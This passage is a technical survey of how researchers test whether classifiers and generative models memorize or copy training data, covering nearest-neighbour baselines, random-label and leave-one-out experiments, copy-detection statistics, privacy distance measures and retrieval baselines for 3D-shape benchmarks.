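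Two other results from Cohen and colleagues fit this explanation. The number of neighbours hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, where the baseline scored 95.23% with one neighbour and 95.22% with 1,000, as one would expect if nearly all the images around a test image had the same label. Accuracy fell from 78.91% to 74.66% on CIFAR-100, where at least half of the 1,000 neighbours had to come from the wrong category. They also fitted logistic regression and a support vector machine to the same features. These standard classifiers draw a boundary between categories instead of looking up neighbours, yet they also matched the network's predictions very closely. The close match with nearest neighbours is therefore no evidence that the network uses them.

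With raw pixels or an embedding from an unrelated model, the comparison instead tests whether the network's answer matches the label of the image that is most similar by a measure independent of the network. High agreement is then less automatic, but the investigator still needs a control learner measured with the same embedding. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the network could be retrieving stored examples by a similarity measure of its own that the outside embedding doesn't capture.

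### Networks that memorize the same random labels

An experiment with random labels shows how serious this last problem is. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 small convolutional networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels, and 20 with random pixels in place of the images. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting points. If memorizing networks all returned the label of the closest training image under the same distance measure, the networks in a group would give the same answers on new images too, whatever that measure was.

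Attri and Guth measured disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty (entropy) of the 20 networks' individual predictions from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction. The result is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities and high if each is confident of a different label. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Attri and Guth also report that networks trained from different starting points spread their predicted labels for a test image evenly over the ten categories.

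A nearest-neighbour baseline with a fixed distance, whether it uses pixels or an outside embedding, gives one answer per test image. If a network's answer is equally likely to be any of the ten labels, it matches the baseline's answer 10% of the time on average, whatever the distance. These networks have certainly memorized their labels, yet they would agree with the baseline no more often than chance. Networks trained on true labels would agree with it far more often, because both are often right. An investigator who treated high agreement as evidence of memorization would therefore pick out the wrong networks.

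The experiment rules out one shared distance, but each network may still look up neighbours by its own distance. That would fit the finding that networks trained on random labels agree with nearest neighbours in their own features. Gu and Tresp had earlier found that networks trained on random labels differ from run to run. They took this variation as evidence that networks differ qualitatively from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are fully determined by their training data and settings. Their argument holds only if the distance is fixed in advance. They also found that networks grew less alike as the share of random labels increased, so disagreement between repeated runs may help to detect partial memorization. But difficult images also cause disagreement, and the investigator must be able to retrain the model.

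Attri and Guth tested the lookup-table idea in another way, by counting how many times a network had to see each image before it had memorized the training set. If a network stored every image and label separately, adding unrelated images should make no difference to this number. In fact it fell as the training set grew. The number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to

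t(n) = a + b/n

for a training set of n images. With a constant batch size and learning rate, a was about 10 for true labels and 35 for random labels, while b was roughly 75,000 for both. By this formula, random labels take about 59 passes with 3,125 images but only about 36 with 50,000.

Multiplying the formula by n gives a fixed start-up number of about 75,000 image presentations plus a constant number for each image, which seems much easier to understand. For random labels, the number of passes still fell as the training set grew when Attri and Guth scaled the batch size and learning rate to keep the number of weight updates per pass about the same. The drop is therefore not only due to larger training sets giving the network more updates in each pass. They don't identify the cause, and their results come from one family of small networks.

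### Lookup tables that generalize

Random-label experiments also led some researchers to argue that networks don't simply memorize real data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) defined memorization as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. It reported that networks train differently on real data than on noise, and that they learn simple patterns before they memorize.

Chatterjee showed that at least one such difference also appears in a system that can only memorize. He replaced the single giant lookup table, which is useless on new images, with a network of small ones. Each table takes k inputs chosen at random from the previous layer's outputs or, in the first layer, from the image's black-and-white pixels. He filled every table by the counting method described in the first section, using the correct label of the whole image as the answer. The network has five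 layers of 1,024 tables and a final table that gives the overall answer. Building the network involves only counting, without gradually adjusting weights or measuring distance.

The table shows its accuracy in separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, where guessing gives 50%.

| Inputs per table (k) | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
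|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 81% | 53% |
| 8 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

With k = 12, the same design can memorize most of a randomly labelled training set, and it still classifies 90% of new images correctly when trained on true labels. Random labels are also harder to fit, since the design needs k = 12 to fit them about as well as it fits true labels with k = 4. So if a neural network fits random labels less easily than true ones, that doesn't prove that it does something other than memorize on real data.

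The size of the tables helps explain why they generalize. A table with 8 inputs has 256 rows, so the 60,000 training images average about 234 per row. Each stored answer is therefore usually a majority vote among many images that share a small feature. A table with 16 inputs has 65,536 rows, more than one for every training image, and many of its stored answers depend on very few examples or are chosen at random.

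This system doesn't fit clearly into either category that the nearest-neighbour comparison is meant to separate. It consists entirely of stored counts, but its answer to a new image doesn't come from any one stored image. On the digits, the single-nearest-neighbour baseline scores 97%, so it must disagree with this system on at least 7% of the test images. On a two-way version of CIFAR-10, both score 63%, against 71% for a convolutional network, but Chatterjee doesn't report whether they get the same images right. A low agreement rate can therefore rule out lookup of the closest example by the chosen distance, but not memorization in a broader sense.

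### Removing an example and retraining

A model may give the same answer as the nearest training example because it learned it from that example, or because the answer is correct and many other examples support it. To find out which, an investigator can remove the example, retrain the model, and see whether the answer changes.

The memorization score from the first section does this for a training example's own label. Computing it directly requires a separate set of training runs without each example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate that this would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error below 0.1. They instead train each model on a random 70% of the examples. About 70% of the models then see any given example and 30% don't, so every model can help estimate every example's score. If 99% of the models that saw an image get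 it right and 30% of the others do, its estimated score is 0.69. By their error bound, the standard error is at most about 0.05 with 2,000 models, the number they used for the large photograph collection ImageNet, and 0.035 with 4,000, the number they used for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Many of the high-scoring images were unusual examples of their category, and others were mislabelled. Few MNIST images had high scores. These results support the long-tail argument for memorizing rare cases.

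The same models can also show how much each training image affects each test image. The influence of training image i on test image j is

infl(i, j) = Pr[correct label on xⱼ, trained with i] − Pr[correct label on xⱼ, trained without i]

Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same category in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had this much influence. In most pairs, the two images were visibly similar.

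This comes close to a direct measurement of how often a classifier relies on one stored neighbour, and the share of images is small. An influence of 0.15 is also far from complete dependence, since training without the image lowers the chance of a correct answer by only 15 percentage points. But the method can miss a test image that has several similar training examples, because the others can often take the place of a missing one. It also misses cases where a neighbour causes a wrong answer, since it looks only for training images that make the correct answer more likely.

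*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar objection to the memorization score. If two near-duplicates are unlike everything else in the training set, a network may memorize both, but each will have a low score because the network can still classify it correctly after training on the other. The paper argues that the score measures whether the network can generalize to an example from the rest of the data. Its own measure of memorization, the accuracy with which a network can predict random labels for its training images, showed no correlation with the Feldman and Zhang scores on CIFAR-100. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) found that CIFAR-100 images with many similar training images tend to have low scores, as we would expect if the objection is correct. To test for retrieval from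 near-duplicates, an investigator would have to remove the whole group from the training set.

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Kwark and colleagues (2026) removed a group of examples for a different purpose, to compare memorization in two sets of networks. They trained the networks to find tumours in images of prostate tissue, using either ordinary colour images of stained tissue or infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared images contained more information, but the networks trained on them did worse on new patients (76.4% against 83.9%) and had a larger gap between training and test accuracy (11.2 points against 6.2). To check whether the infrared networks had memorized more, they removed the 5% of training images that were hardest to learn and trained the networks again. By this measure, memorization was 4.9 points higher in the networks trained on colour images. Removing the hard images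 improved the infrared networks' test accuracy by 2.4 points.

The researchers conclude that the infrared networks had relied on misleading patterns shared by many images. Their method is a rough approximation, since it removes many images at once and the networks never fully fitted the hard images. Still, a model that fails on new data may have learned a bad rule, in which case a nearest-neighbour baseline might not reveal the problem.

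Oh and colleagues had more success with a different baseline, a second network trained on infrared images averaged down to a single spectrum, with no shapes or textures left. Its predictions matched those of the full infrared network on 84% of the test images, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.26 for stained tissue. The full infrared network apparently made little use of the shapes in its images.

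### Changing the neighbour's label

Removing a neighbour often isn't enough to distinguish retrieval from learning, because the next-closest example tends to have the same label. In the earlier student example, the lookup table and the cut-off rule both predict that a student who studied for 7.5 hours will pass, and removing the closest stored student, who studied for 8 hours, changes neither prediction.

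Changing the eight-hour student's result to "fail" makes the lookup table predict a fail for the student at 7.5 hours. The rule also predicts a fail, because with so few students this one change moves the cut-off with the fewest errors from 6 hours to 8.5. This test can distinguish the two methods only with more data. If twenty stored students who passed were spread evenly from 7 to 10 hours, changing the result of the one closest to 7.5 would reverse the table's answer but not the rule's.

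To test whether a prediction depends on its nearest training example, an investigator can change that example's label, retrain the model, and check whether the model now predicts the new label. If it does, the original prediction depended on that example, whatever the overall agreement rate was. The test is most informative when the example is surrounded by others with the same original label. Networks that fit every training label may predict the changed label for inputs close to the example, so the investigator should also retrain control learners with the changed label. Nakkiran and Bansal did a similar experiment on a group of images by relabelling cats.

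The experiment takes a lot of computing time, mainly because results vary randomly between training runs. With 50 runs before the change and 50 after it, the estimated change in the probability of an answer has a standard error of up to 0.1. Attri and Guth trained 20 small networks on true labels in about 52 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, 100 runs would take more than four hours for a single test image.

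The investigator could use random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, so that each training run serves many test images at once. In each run, the investigator would change the labels of a random 5% of the training images. Over 1,000 runs, each test image's nearest neighbour would have a changed label about 50 times, and the other runs would serve as the comparison. This would take just under two days at the same speed and would cover the whole test set, though the changed labels would make every model slightly worse. Even this is not feasible for a model that takes weeks to train.

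Retraining only part of the model takes much less computation but doesn't work well. Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a network trained on all the data and retrained only its final layer on each subset. This completely failed to detect memorized examples and gave much worse estimates of influence. Most of the memorization was evidently in the features, which the network had learned from data that included the "removed" examples. The same problem arises if an investigator deletes an example from the nearest-neighbour baseline's store but still measures distance with the original network's features. It also arises with Yang and colleagues' hybrid of a network and a lookup. An investigator can delete an example from the hybrid's store at once, but the network half has still learned from it.

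## Distance tests for generative models

Changing a neighbour's label works for a classifier because each input has one answer to check. A generator turns random numbers into an image, a row of a table or a passage of text, and two very different outputs can both be good, so there is no single answer to check. Investigators therefore use the distance comparison from the first section to test whether generated samples lie closer to the training set than held-out examples do.

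The usual quality scores for generators don't detect retrieval. The best known, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares summary statistics of real and generated images in an embedding. A program that returned randomly chosen training images would match those statistics almost perfectly and get an excellent score.

### The three-sample test

Meehan and colleagues use three sets of examples: the training set T, n held-out examples and m generated samples. For every held-out and generated example x, they compute the squared distance to the nearest training example:

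d(x) = min ‖x − t‖² over all t in T

They then sort the n + m distances from smallest to largest, number them from 1, and add up the ranks of the generated samples to get R. The Mann–Whitney statistic

U = R − m(m + 1)/2

is the number of pairs, each with one generated and one held-out example, in which the generated one lies farther from the training set. Dividing U by mn estimates the probability described in the first section, which is one half if the generator matches the real distribution.

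Suppose four held-out examples have distances 3, 5, 6 and 8, and four generated samples have distances 1, 2, 4 and 7. The generated samples take ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7, so R = 14 and U = 14 − 10 = 4. The generated sample is farther in 4 of the 16 pairs, or 25%. To judge whether a shortfall like this could be chance, the test converts U into a z-score:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

If the generator matches the real distribution and each set has more than 20 members, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Values far below zero indicate copying, and those far above zero indicate *underfitting*, where samples lie too far from real data. The example gives Z = −1.2, but four examples of each kind are too few for the approximation. With 100 of each, the same 25% would give Z = −6.1.

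Z therefore depends on both the amount of copying and the number of samples. With n examples of each kind, it is roughly (U/mn − ½)√(6n). A generator whose samples are farther from the training data in 48% of pairs would score −0.5 with 100 examples of each kind and −4.9 with 10,000. Anyone comparing two generators should use the same sample sizes or compare the percentages.

A generator may copy in one region and underfit in another, which can bring the overall percentage back to 50%. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells with k-means, which groups nearby points, and calculate Z in each cell. Their summary score, C_T, averages the cell scores, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out data and leaving out cells with too few generated samples.

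Averaging the cell scores can hide the problem again. For a generator of handwritten digits, one cell scored −8.54 and another +3.30. If these were the only cells and contained equal shares of the held-out data, the average would be −2.6, which describes neither cell well. An investigator can also use the individual scores to decide which samples to inspect.

### Results on models made to copy

To test the method on known copying, Meehan and colleagues used a *kernel density estimator*, which picks a training example at random and adds normally distributed noise of width σ. As σ shrinks to zero, the outputs become exact training examples, and if σ is too large, they blur. The best σ lies in between and makes real data outside the training set most probable.

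One experiment used two-dimensional points arranged in two crescents and varied the width σ from 0.001 to 10. FID and two other established tests gave nearly the same result at every width from the best one down to those that produced near-exact copies. The score C_T was close to zero at the best width and changed sharply on either side of it.

One older method did respond slightly to copying. It mixes equal numbers of training examples and generated samples, then checks whether each point's nearest neighbour comes from the same set. Copying should make training examples and generated samples nearest neighbours of each other. But a set of random copies as large as the training set repeats some examples and misses about 37% of the training examples, which weakens the response.

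The two-sample nearest-neighbour test failed completely to detect copying on MNIST digits when Meehan and colleagues compared 10,000 generated samples with 10,000 of the 60,000 training images. Most copied images had their originals outside that subset, and the generators that copied most got the best scores. Any nearest-neighbour test can fail in the same way if the investigator searches only part of the training set.

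The new test wasn't perfectly calibrated on MNIST either. The best width scored as slightly overfitted, and Meehan and colleagues describe scores from about −13 to 13 as the transition between copying and underfitting. A score of −5 would be extremely unlikely if the generator matched the real distribution exactly, but on these data it could come from a generator close to the best of its kind.

In tests of trained networks, *variational autoencoders*, which generate images from short random codes, scored lower on MNIST as their layers got wider, so wider networks copied more. BigGAN, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, scored well below zero for most settings of its *truncation threshold*. A low threshold rejects unusual random inputs and produces more typical images.

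The evidence of copying is weaker for BigGAN than for the kernel density estimators. Typical images vary less than real ones, and this alone can put them closer to the training data. The held-out set also had only 50 images per category, enough for three cells. At a threshold of 2, a cell of coffee images that Meehan and colleagues class as copied scored −1.46, and one of soap bubbles scored −1.00. A generator that matched the real distribution would score below −1 in about one cell in six.

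### A definition for each training example

Dividing the space into cells doesn't help if copies and poor samples fall in the same cell. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a generator that returns a random training example 40% of the time and otherwise draws from a blurred version of the two crescents. The three-sample test detected no copying. An exact copy is closer to the training set than any held-out example, so the copies add nothing to U. If the blurred samples are farther away than held-out examples in 83% of pairs, then generated samples are farther away in 0.6 × 0.83, or about 50%, of all pairs, the same as for a perfect generator.

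Their alternative defines copying one training example at a time. Let p(B) be the share of real data that falls in a region B, and q(B) the share of the generator's output. A generated sample x′ is a *(λ, γ)-copy* of the training example x if there is a ball B centred on x such that

- x′ lies in B,
- q(B) ≥ λ·p(B), and
- p(B) ≤ γ.

The investigator chooses λ, which is greater than 1 and sets how heavily the generator must over-produce samples near x. The other parameter, γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets the largest fraction of real data the ball may contain. Suppose λ is 20 and γ is 0.001. If a ball around one training photograph contains one in 100,000 real faces but one in 1,000 generated faces, the generator over-produces that region by a factor of 100, so every generated face inside the ball counts as a copy. If λ were 200, this ball would not qualify.

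The *data-copy rate* is the share of the generator's output that is copied. It is 100% for a program that returns random training examples, 0% for a perfect generator and 40% for the mixture that the earlier test failed to detect.

A low λ can produce false alarms. Meehan and colleagues distinguish copying from over-representation using the example of a distribution with two equally common groups and a generator that models one group perfectly and omits the other. This generator copies no training examples, but if the groups are well separated, it over-produces the first by a factor of nearly two, in small balls as well as large ones. With λ = 1.5 and a large enough training set, the formal definition would count nearly all its output as copies. So λ should be well above any imbalance between categories that the investigator would accept.

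To estimate the rate, Bhattacharjee and colleagues look for the largest qualifying ball around each training example and count how many generated samples fall inside. They can draw as many samples as they like from the generator, but they know the real distribution only through the training set. The relevant balls are often so small that they contain no other training example, which makes it hard to estimate p(B), the probability that a sample from the real distribution falls in a ball B.

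The amount of real data in a small ball can be estimated by measuring a larger ball with the same centre and scaling down. If the data vary in k dimensions and are smooth at small scales, the amount of data in a ball grows as the radius to the power k. For example, if a ball contains 1% of two-dimensional data, a ball with a tenth of its radius contains about 0.01%. Proofs show that the estimate is accurate with high probability given enough smooth data, and that without some smoothness condition the amount of data needed has no upper limit.

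The definition doesn't need a held-out set, but it still depends on the distance metric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a program that applies a colour filter to its training images. The outputs are far from the originals in pixel space, so the definition doesn't count them as copies, although anyone who saw the images side by side would call them copies.

### The ratio of the first and second neighbours

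A simpler test needs neither held-out data nor a density estimate. For each generated sample, the investigator measures the distance d₁ to the closest training example and the distance d₂ to the second closest. A small ratio d₁/d₂ means the sample is much closer to one training example than to any other, which makes it a candidate copy. Dividing by d₂ adjusts for how closely spaced the training examples are in that region.

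The threshold needs care because new samples can also have one unusually close neighbour. Suppose the training examples near a sample are scattered evenly in k dimensions. Given the distance to the second-closest, the closest is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The probability that c·d₁ is less than d₂ is then the volume of a ball with 1/c of the radius, as a fraction of the whole:

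Pr(c·d₁ < d₂) = (1/c)^k

The rule 1.82·d₁ < d₂ flags a sample if the distance to its closest training example (d₁) is less than 55% of the distance to its second closest (d₂). In five dimensions, it flags 5% of new samples by chance.

| Dimensions in which the data vary | New samples flagged by 1.82·d₁ < d₂ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0006% |

The investigator rarely knows the number of dimensions, and real data are not evenly spread. Running the same rule on held-out examples gives a more reliable false-alarm rate. If the rule flags 4% of held-out images and 6% of generated ones, only the 2-point difference is evidence of copying.

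Duplicates in the training set can keep this test from detecting copies. If the same photograph occurs twice, an exact copy of it has d₁ = d₂ = 0, and the test misses it because 1.82 × 0 is not less than 0. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If a generated image is at distance 1 from a training photograph and 1.5 from a recropped version of that photograph, the ratio is 1.5, which is below the 1.82 threshold, so the rule doesn't flag the image.

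Let e be the distance from the generated image to the original, and δ the distance from the original to its near-duplicate. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the generated image to the near-duplicate is between δ − e and δ + e. The near-duplicate therefore always hides the copy if δ is at most 0.82e, and never hides it if δ is more than 2.82e.

This failure matters because generators are most likely to reproduce duplicated examples. Van den Burg and Williams (2021) point out in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* that duplicates receive extra weight in the model and that common datasets contain many of them. An investigator should therefore merge duplicates in the list that the test searches before computing d₂. If the investigator also merges photographs that are merely similar, d₂ grows and new images start to look like copies. Removing duplicates before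 training is a different step, which changes the model and may reduce copying.

Ordinary training practices can create duplicates too. In *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026) train an image generator on ImageNet photographs and their mirror images. A mirror image may be far from the original in pixels but very close to it in an embedding. Their method also gives extra weight to images that a model rates as especially probable for their category. When this weighting was strong, the top-ranked images of triumphal arches were different views of the Arch of Constantine in Rome. An embedding that groups pictures by subject might place these views close together, so a generated copy of one could be nearly as close to its second-nearest training example as to its nearest.

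### Held-out controls in 2026

*Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* uses held-out data instead of the second neighbour. Its two networks generate sets of 20 brain measurements for a person of a given age and sex. The researchers trained them on 80% of the participants from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and held out the other 20%. Before the two groups are balanced, even a perfect generator's samples would be closest to a training participant 80% of the time, because there are four times as many training participants as held-out ones.

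To correct this, the researchers randomly sampled people from the larger set, within groups of similar age and sex, to make the two sets the same size. After that, 49.8% of one network's samples and 50.0% of the other's were closer to the training set, which rules out widespread copying of those measurements.

The result doesn't rule out a small amount of copying, partly because balancing the sets removes about three-quarters of the training participants from the search, along with the originals of about three-quarters of any copies. Suppose 2% of the samples were exact copies. A quarter of these, or 0.5% of all samples, would still have their originals in the search and would count as closer to training. The other 99.5% would split evenly, bringing the total closer to training to 50.25%. The two networks' results differ from each other by nearly as much as this total differs from 50%. Repeating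 the test with different random subsets would let the investigator search all the training participants.

A sample that resembles no real person also tends to have a ratio near 1, since it is about equally far from both sets. A ratio near 1 therefore can't show by itself that a generator has learned the real distribution. The study also checked whether the networks reproduced the real spread of each measurement. Both reproduced it well at 20 measurements, but the simpler network failed badly at 100 and 200.

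Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, report an average similarity rather than a percentage. Their Drifting Model generates an ImageNet-style picture in one step, while most competing methods need many. For each generated picture, they searched all 1.28 million training images for the one with the most similar embedding from CLIP, a widely used image-embedding model. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

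| Images compared with the training set | Average similarity to the closest training image |
|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2, an existing many-step generator, no guidance | 0.845 |
| Drifting Model | 0.850 |
| SiT-XL/2, guidance 1.5 | 0.870 |
| Held-out ImageNet images | 0.890 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that their generator is "firmly in the non-memorizing regime". The comparison with held-out images is better evidence than a few hand-picked neighbours would be, and it makes copying on a large scale unlikely. But an average is a poor detector of occasional copies. If 2% of the output had been exact copies, each with similarity 1, and the rest had averaged 0.850, the overall average would have been

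0.98 × 0.850 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.853

To reach the held-out average of 0.890, such a generator would have to copy nearly 27% of the time.

Poor samples also lower the average. A distorted animal may not closely resemble any photograph, so it makes the generator look more original. For a model of this type and size, Deng and colleagues also report a *precision* (the share of samples that fall inside the region occupied by real images) of 0.79, so about a fifth fell outside by that measure. The table shows that guidance, a technique that pushes images towards the requested category, raised SiT's average by 0.025. Exact copying of 16% of the images would have raised it by the same amount, so an investigator can't tell from the average which of these causes is responsible.

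The smallest distances are more informative. An investigator can find the distance that only 1% of held-out images fall below, then count how many generated images fall below it. If 2% of the generated images are copies and the rest behave like held-out images, about 3% of them will fall below it. With 1,000 images of each kind, that is about 30 generated images against 10 held-out ones, which would be hard to explain by chance. The three-sample test would give a score of only about −0.8 on the same data. The investigator can also look at the 30 images.

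### Memorization of individual examples

All these tests start from a limited set of samples. Van den Burg and Williams object that a model may have memorized training examples even if no copies appear in that set. The model may produce a particular training example only once in a million samples, or in a form that the distance measure doesn't match to the original. For example, a comparison of raw pixels can fail to detect a copy of a photograph that has been shifted by a few pixels.

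They propose a score for generators that assign a probability to every possible output. It adapts the leave-one-out score for classifiers:

M(i) = log P(xᵢ, trained with i) − log P(xᵢ, trained without i)

P is averaged over repeated training runs. A score of zero means that removing the example does not change the probability the model assigns to it, and a score of 10 means that including it multiplies that probability by about 22,000. The method avoids retraining for every example by dividing the data into ten parts, training ten models that each omit one part, and repeating this ten times with new divisions. Each example is then in the training data of 90 models and absent from that of the other 10.

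For comparison, Van den Burg and Williams also computed a neighbour score for every training example by dividing its distance to the closest held-out image by its distance to the closest generated image. Values above 1 suggest memorization. In a variational autoencoder trained on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, the two scores showed no strong correlation. They conclude that neighbour tests can detect memorization across a whole model but are unreliable for individual examples, because a single ratio depends heavily on which samples the generator happens to produce.

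The score also detected memorization that comparing training and test performance would have missed. On MNIST, training more slowly removed the gap between the two but only lowered the highest score from about 210 to about 80. One image was a far outlier when left out of the training set, but as probable as an average image of the same digit when included.

That digit shows why the two kinds of test can disagree. The model gave it average probability only when it was in the training set, which is memorization in Feldman's sense. But because that probability is only average, the model's output may not be unusually concentrated near the digit, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition might not count this as copying. A distance test or the data-copy rate is better for finding out what the generator will output, while the leave-one-out score is better for finding out which people's data the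 model depends on.

The score has practical limits. It can't be computed for generators that don't provide probabilities, such as BigGAN. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, and retraining a large model 100 times is rarely possible. Near-duplicates can also lower each other's scores, as they do with classifiers.

### Distance to closest record

Companies and hospitals sometimes share a synthetic table in place of one containing real people's records. *Distance to closest record* is the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest row of the real table. A publisher may compare the average, median or a low percentile of these distances with the same figure for held-out people, and treat a similar result as evidence of privacy. The brain-imaging study suggests "privacy-preserving surrogate cohorts" as one use for its networks, so readers could easily take its balanced ratio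 as evidence of privacy too.

Van den Burg and Williams's objection is stronger here, because each person is owed privacy and the measure describes the table as a whole. Suppose 20 rows of a 10,000-row synthetic table reproduce the record of one patient with a rare disease. Those rows are 0.2% of the table, so they barely change the median or even the fifth percentile, but anyone who has the table can read that patient's record.

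The choice of distance is also a problem, because the distance between two rows may not reflect how much one reveals about the other. A synthetic row might repeat a patient's age, postcode and diagnosis exactly but differ in thirty laboratory results. Its distance to the real row would be large, but a neighbour who knows the patient's age and postcode could learn the diagnosis from it. Conversely, two healthy people of the same age may have nearly identical rows, so a synthetic row close to both reveals little about either.

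A held-out comparison can still catch a generator that copies a large part of its table, and it is easy to run because it needs only the rows. A privacy guarantee requires a limit that applies to every individual. Van den Burg and Williams show that if a training method satisfies the standard definition of differential privacy with strength ε, no example's score on their measure can exceed ε. The reverse doesn't hold, so low measured scores don't prove privacy.

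### Why perfect training would produce copies

The brain-imaging networks are *diffusion models*, which learn to generate data by removing noise. During training, the program takes a training example y, adds random noise ε, and asks the network to predict the noise from the result:

z = √a·y + √(1 − a)·ε

Here a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate a new sample, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it in many small steps.

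The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is always the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. During training, the only possible originals are the n training examples. The best possible estimate of the original is therefore

ŷ = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − √a·yᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a)))

This is a soft nearest-neighbour lookup. Every training example contributes, and those closest to the noisy input contribute most. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the closest example.

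Suppose there are two training examples, at 0 and 10, and the noisy value is 4, ignoring the scaling by √a for simplicity. With noise of width 10, the two examples have weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, and the estimate is 4.75. With noise of width 2, the weights are 92% and 8%, and the estimate is 0.76. With noise of width 1, the estimate is 0.0005. A program that follows these estimates as the noise falls to zero ends up at one of the training examples, so it can never generate a new value such as 5, even if that value is plausible.

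The same reasoning applies to flow matching, a related method used by Falkiewicz and colleagues, because its loss is also a squared error over a finite set of training examples. If the developer gives some examples extra weight, the perfect solution copies those more often. Falkiewicz and colleagues found that their original weights would have concentrated nearly all the training on a small number of images, so they reduced the contrast between the weights and capped the largest 1% in each category. Even then, only about 30,000 ImageNet images, or 30 per category, had weights above zero at a given setting, though a small share of the sampling was reserved for the other images. Weighting can therefore make a training set of 1.28 million images far smaller in effect, and a test for copying should examine the heavily weighted images separately.

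A diffusion network that generates anything new has not reached the minimum of its training loss. It may have too few weights to represent the exact solution, or training may stop before reaching it. Both explanations suggest that copying should decline as the training set grows, because the same network has more examples to store and the same amount of training includes fewer passes over each one.

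### Copying and the size of the training set

The kernel density estimator shows how far the size of the training set can change the result even when the method of generation stays the same. Suppose the real data are scattered at random along a line, and the generator adds normally distributed noise of width 0.01 to a randomly chosen training example. If there are N training examples per unit of length and the noise has size |z|, the probability in the three-sample test is

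Pr(generated sample is farther) = ½(1 − average of e^(−4N|z|))

| Training examples per unit of length | Generated sample is farther from the training set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% of pairs |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 49% |

The generator produces every sample by retrieving one stored training example and adding noise of width 0.01. The copying is obvious when there is one training example per unit, but with 1,000 per unit, the test needs thousands of held-out examples to detect anything wrong. At that density the training examples are about 0.001 apart, so the noise usually carries a sample past several of them, and its nearest neighbour is rarely the one it came from.

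Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept this consequence. They define copying by the distribution of the output, whatever procedure produced it, so a kernel density estimator stops copying in their sense once its output is smooth enough. This limits the use of distance tests for deciding whether a model retrieves or learns. A test can show that a generator's outputs stay too close to particular training examples, but normal distances don't show that the generator works without retrieving them.

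No single training-set size is safe for all data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any number of examples and any noise width, there is a distribution on which a kernel density estimator has at least a one-in-three chance of a data-copy rate of 10% or more. The amount of data needed to bring neighbours closer grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for the nearest-neighbour baseline. An image generator trained on a million examples may therefore still be in the sparse part of the table, unless the images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow.

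## Benchmarks re-run against a retrieval baseline

Distance tests examine a model's individual outputs, but claims about a model usually rest on its benchmark score. Several research groups have tested how much of such a score could come from retrieval by running a retrieval program on a published benchmark and comparing its results with those of the leading models. They have done this in 3D vision, question answering, software engineering and drug design.

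### Three-dimensional shapes from one picture

Tatarchenko and colleagues tested three networks that take one picture of an object and output its full shape, including the side the camera can't see. They used all 55 classes of ShapeNet, a collection of computer-made object models, although many earlier papers had used only the 13 largest. They randomly split the shapes in each class into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They scored each prediction by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the volume shared by the predicted and correct shapes divided by the total volume the two cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for shapes that don't overlap to 1 for identical shapes.

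They also built two baselines that can recognize objects but not reconstruct them. The clustering baseline sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and averages each group into one shape. An image classifier picks a group for each test picture, and the program outputs that group's average, so it has only 500 possible answers. The retrieval baseline describes each training shape by its similarity to all the other training shapes, compressed to 512 numbers. A network learns to predict these numbers from a picture, and the program returns the training shape whose numbers best match the prediction.

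The retrieval baseline had a higher mean and median IoU than all three networks, and it did best in 30 of the 55 classes. The clustering baseline also beat two of the networks, OGN and AtlasNet. On one picture of a motorcycle, the networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, clustering scored 0.46 and retrieval scored 0.57. The oracle, which uses the correct answer to pick the best training shape, scored 0.76.

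This retrieval program is more sophisticated than a plain lookup table, because it contains a large image network already trained on ImageNet photographs and learned its measure of similarity from the 3D shapes. Losing to it therefore reflects less badly on a model than losing to a search over raw pixels would. But the program only returns stored shapes, so its score shows that a program can lead this benchmark without reconstructing anything. Tatarchenko and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which many shapes within a class are so alike that a typical test shape has a very similar one in the training set.

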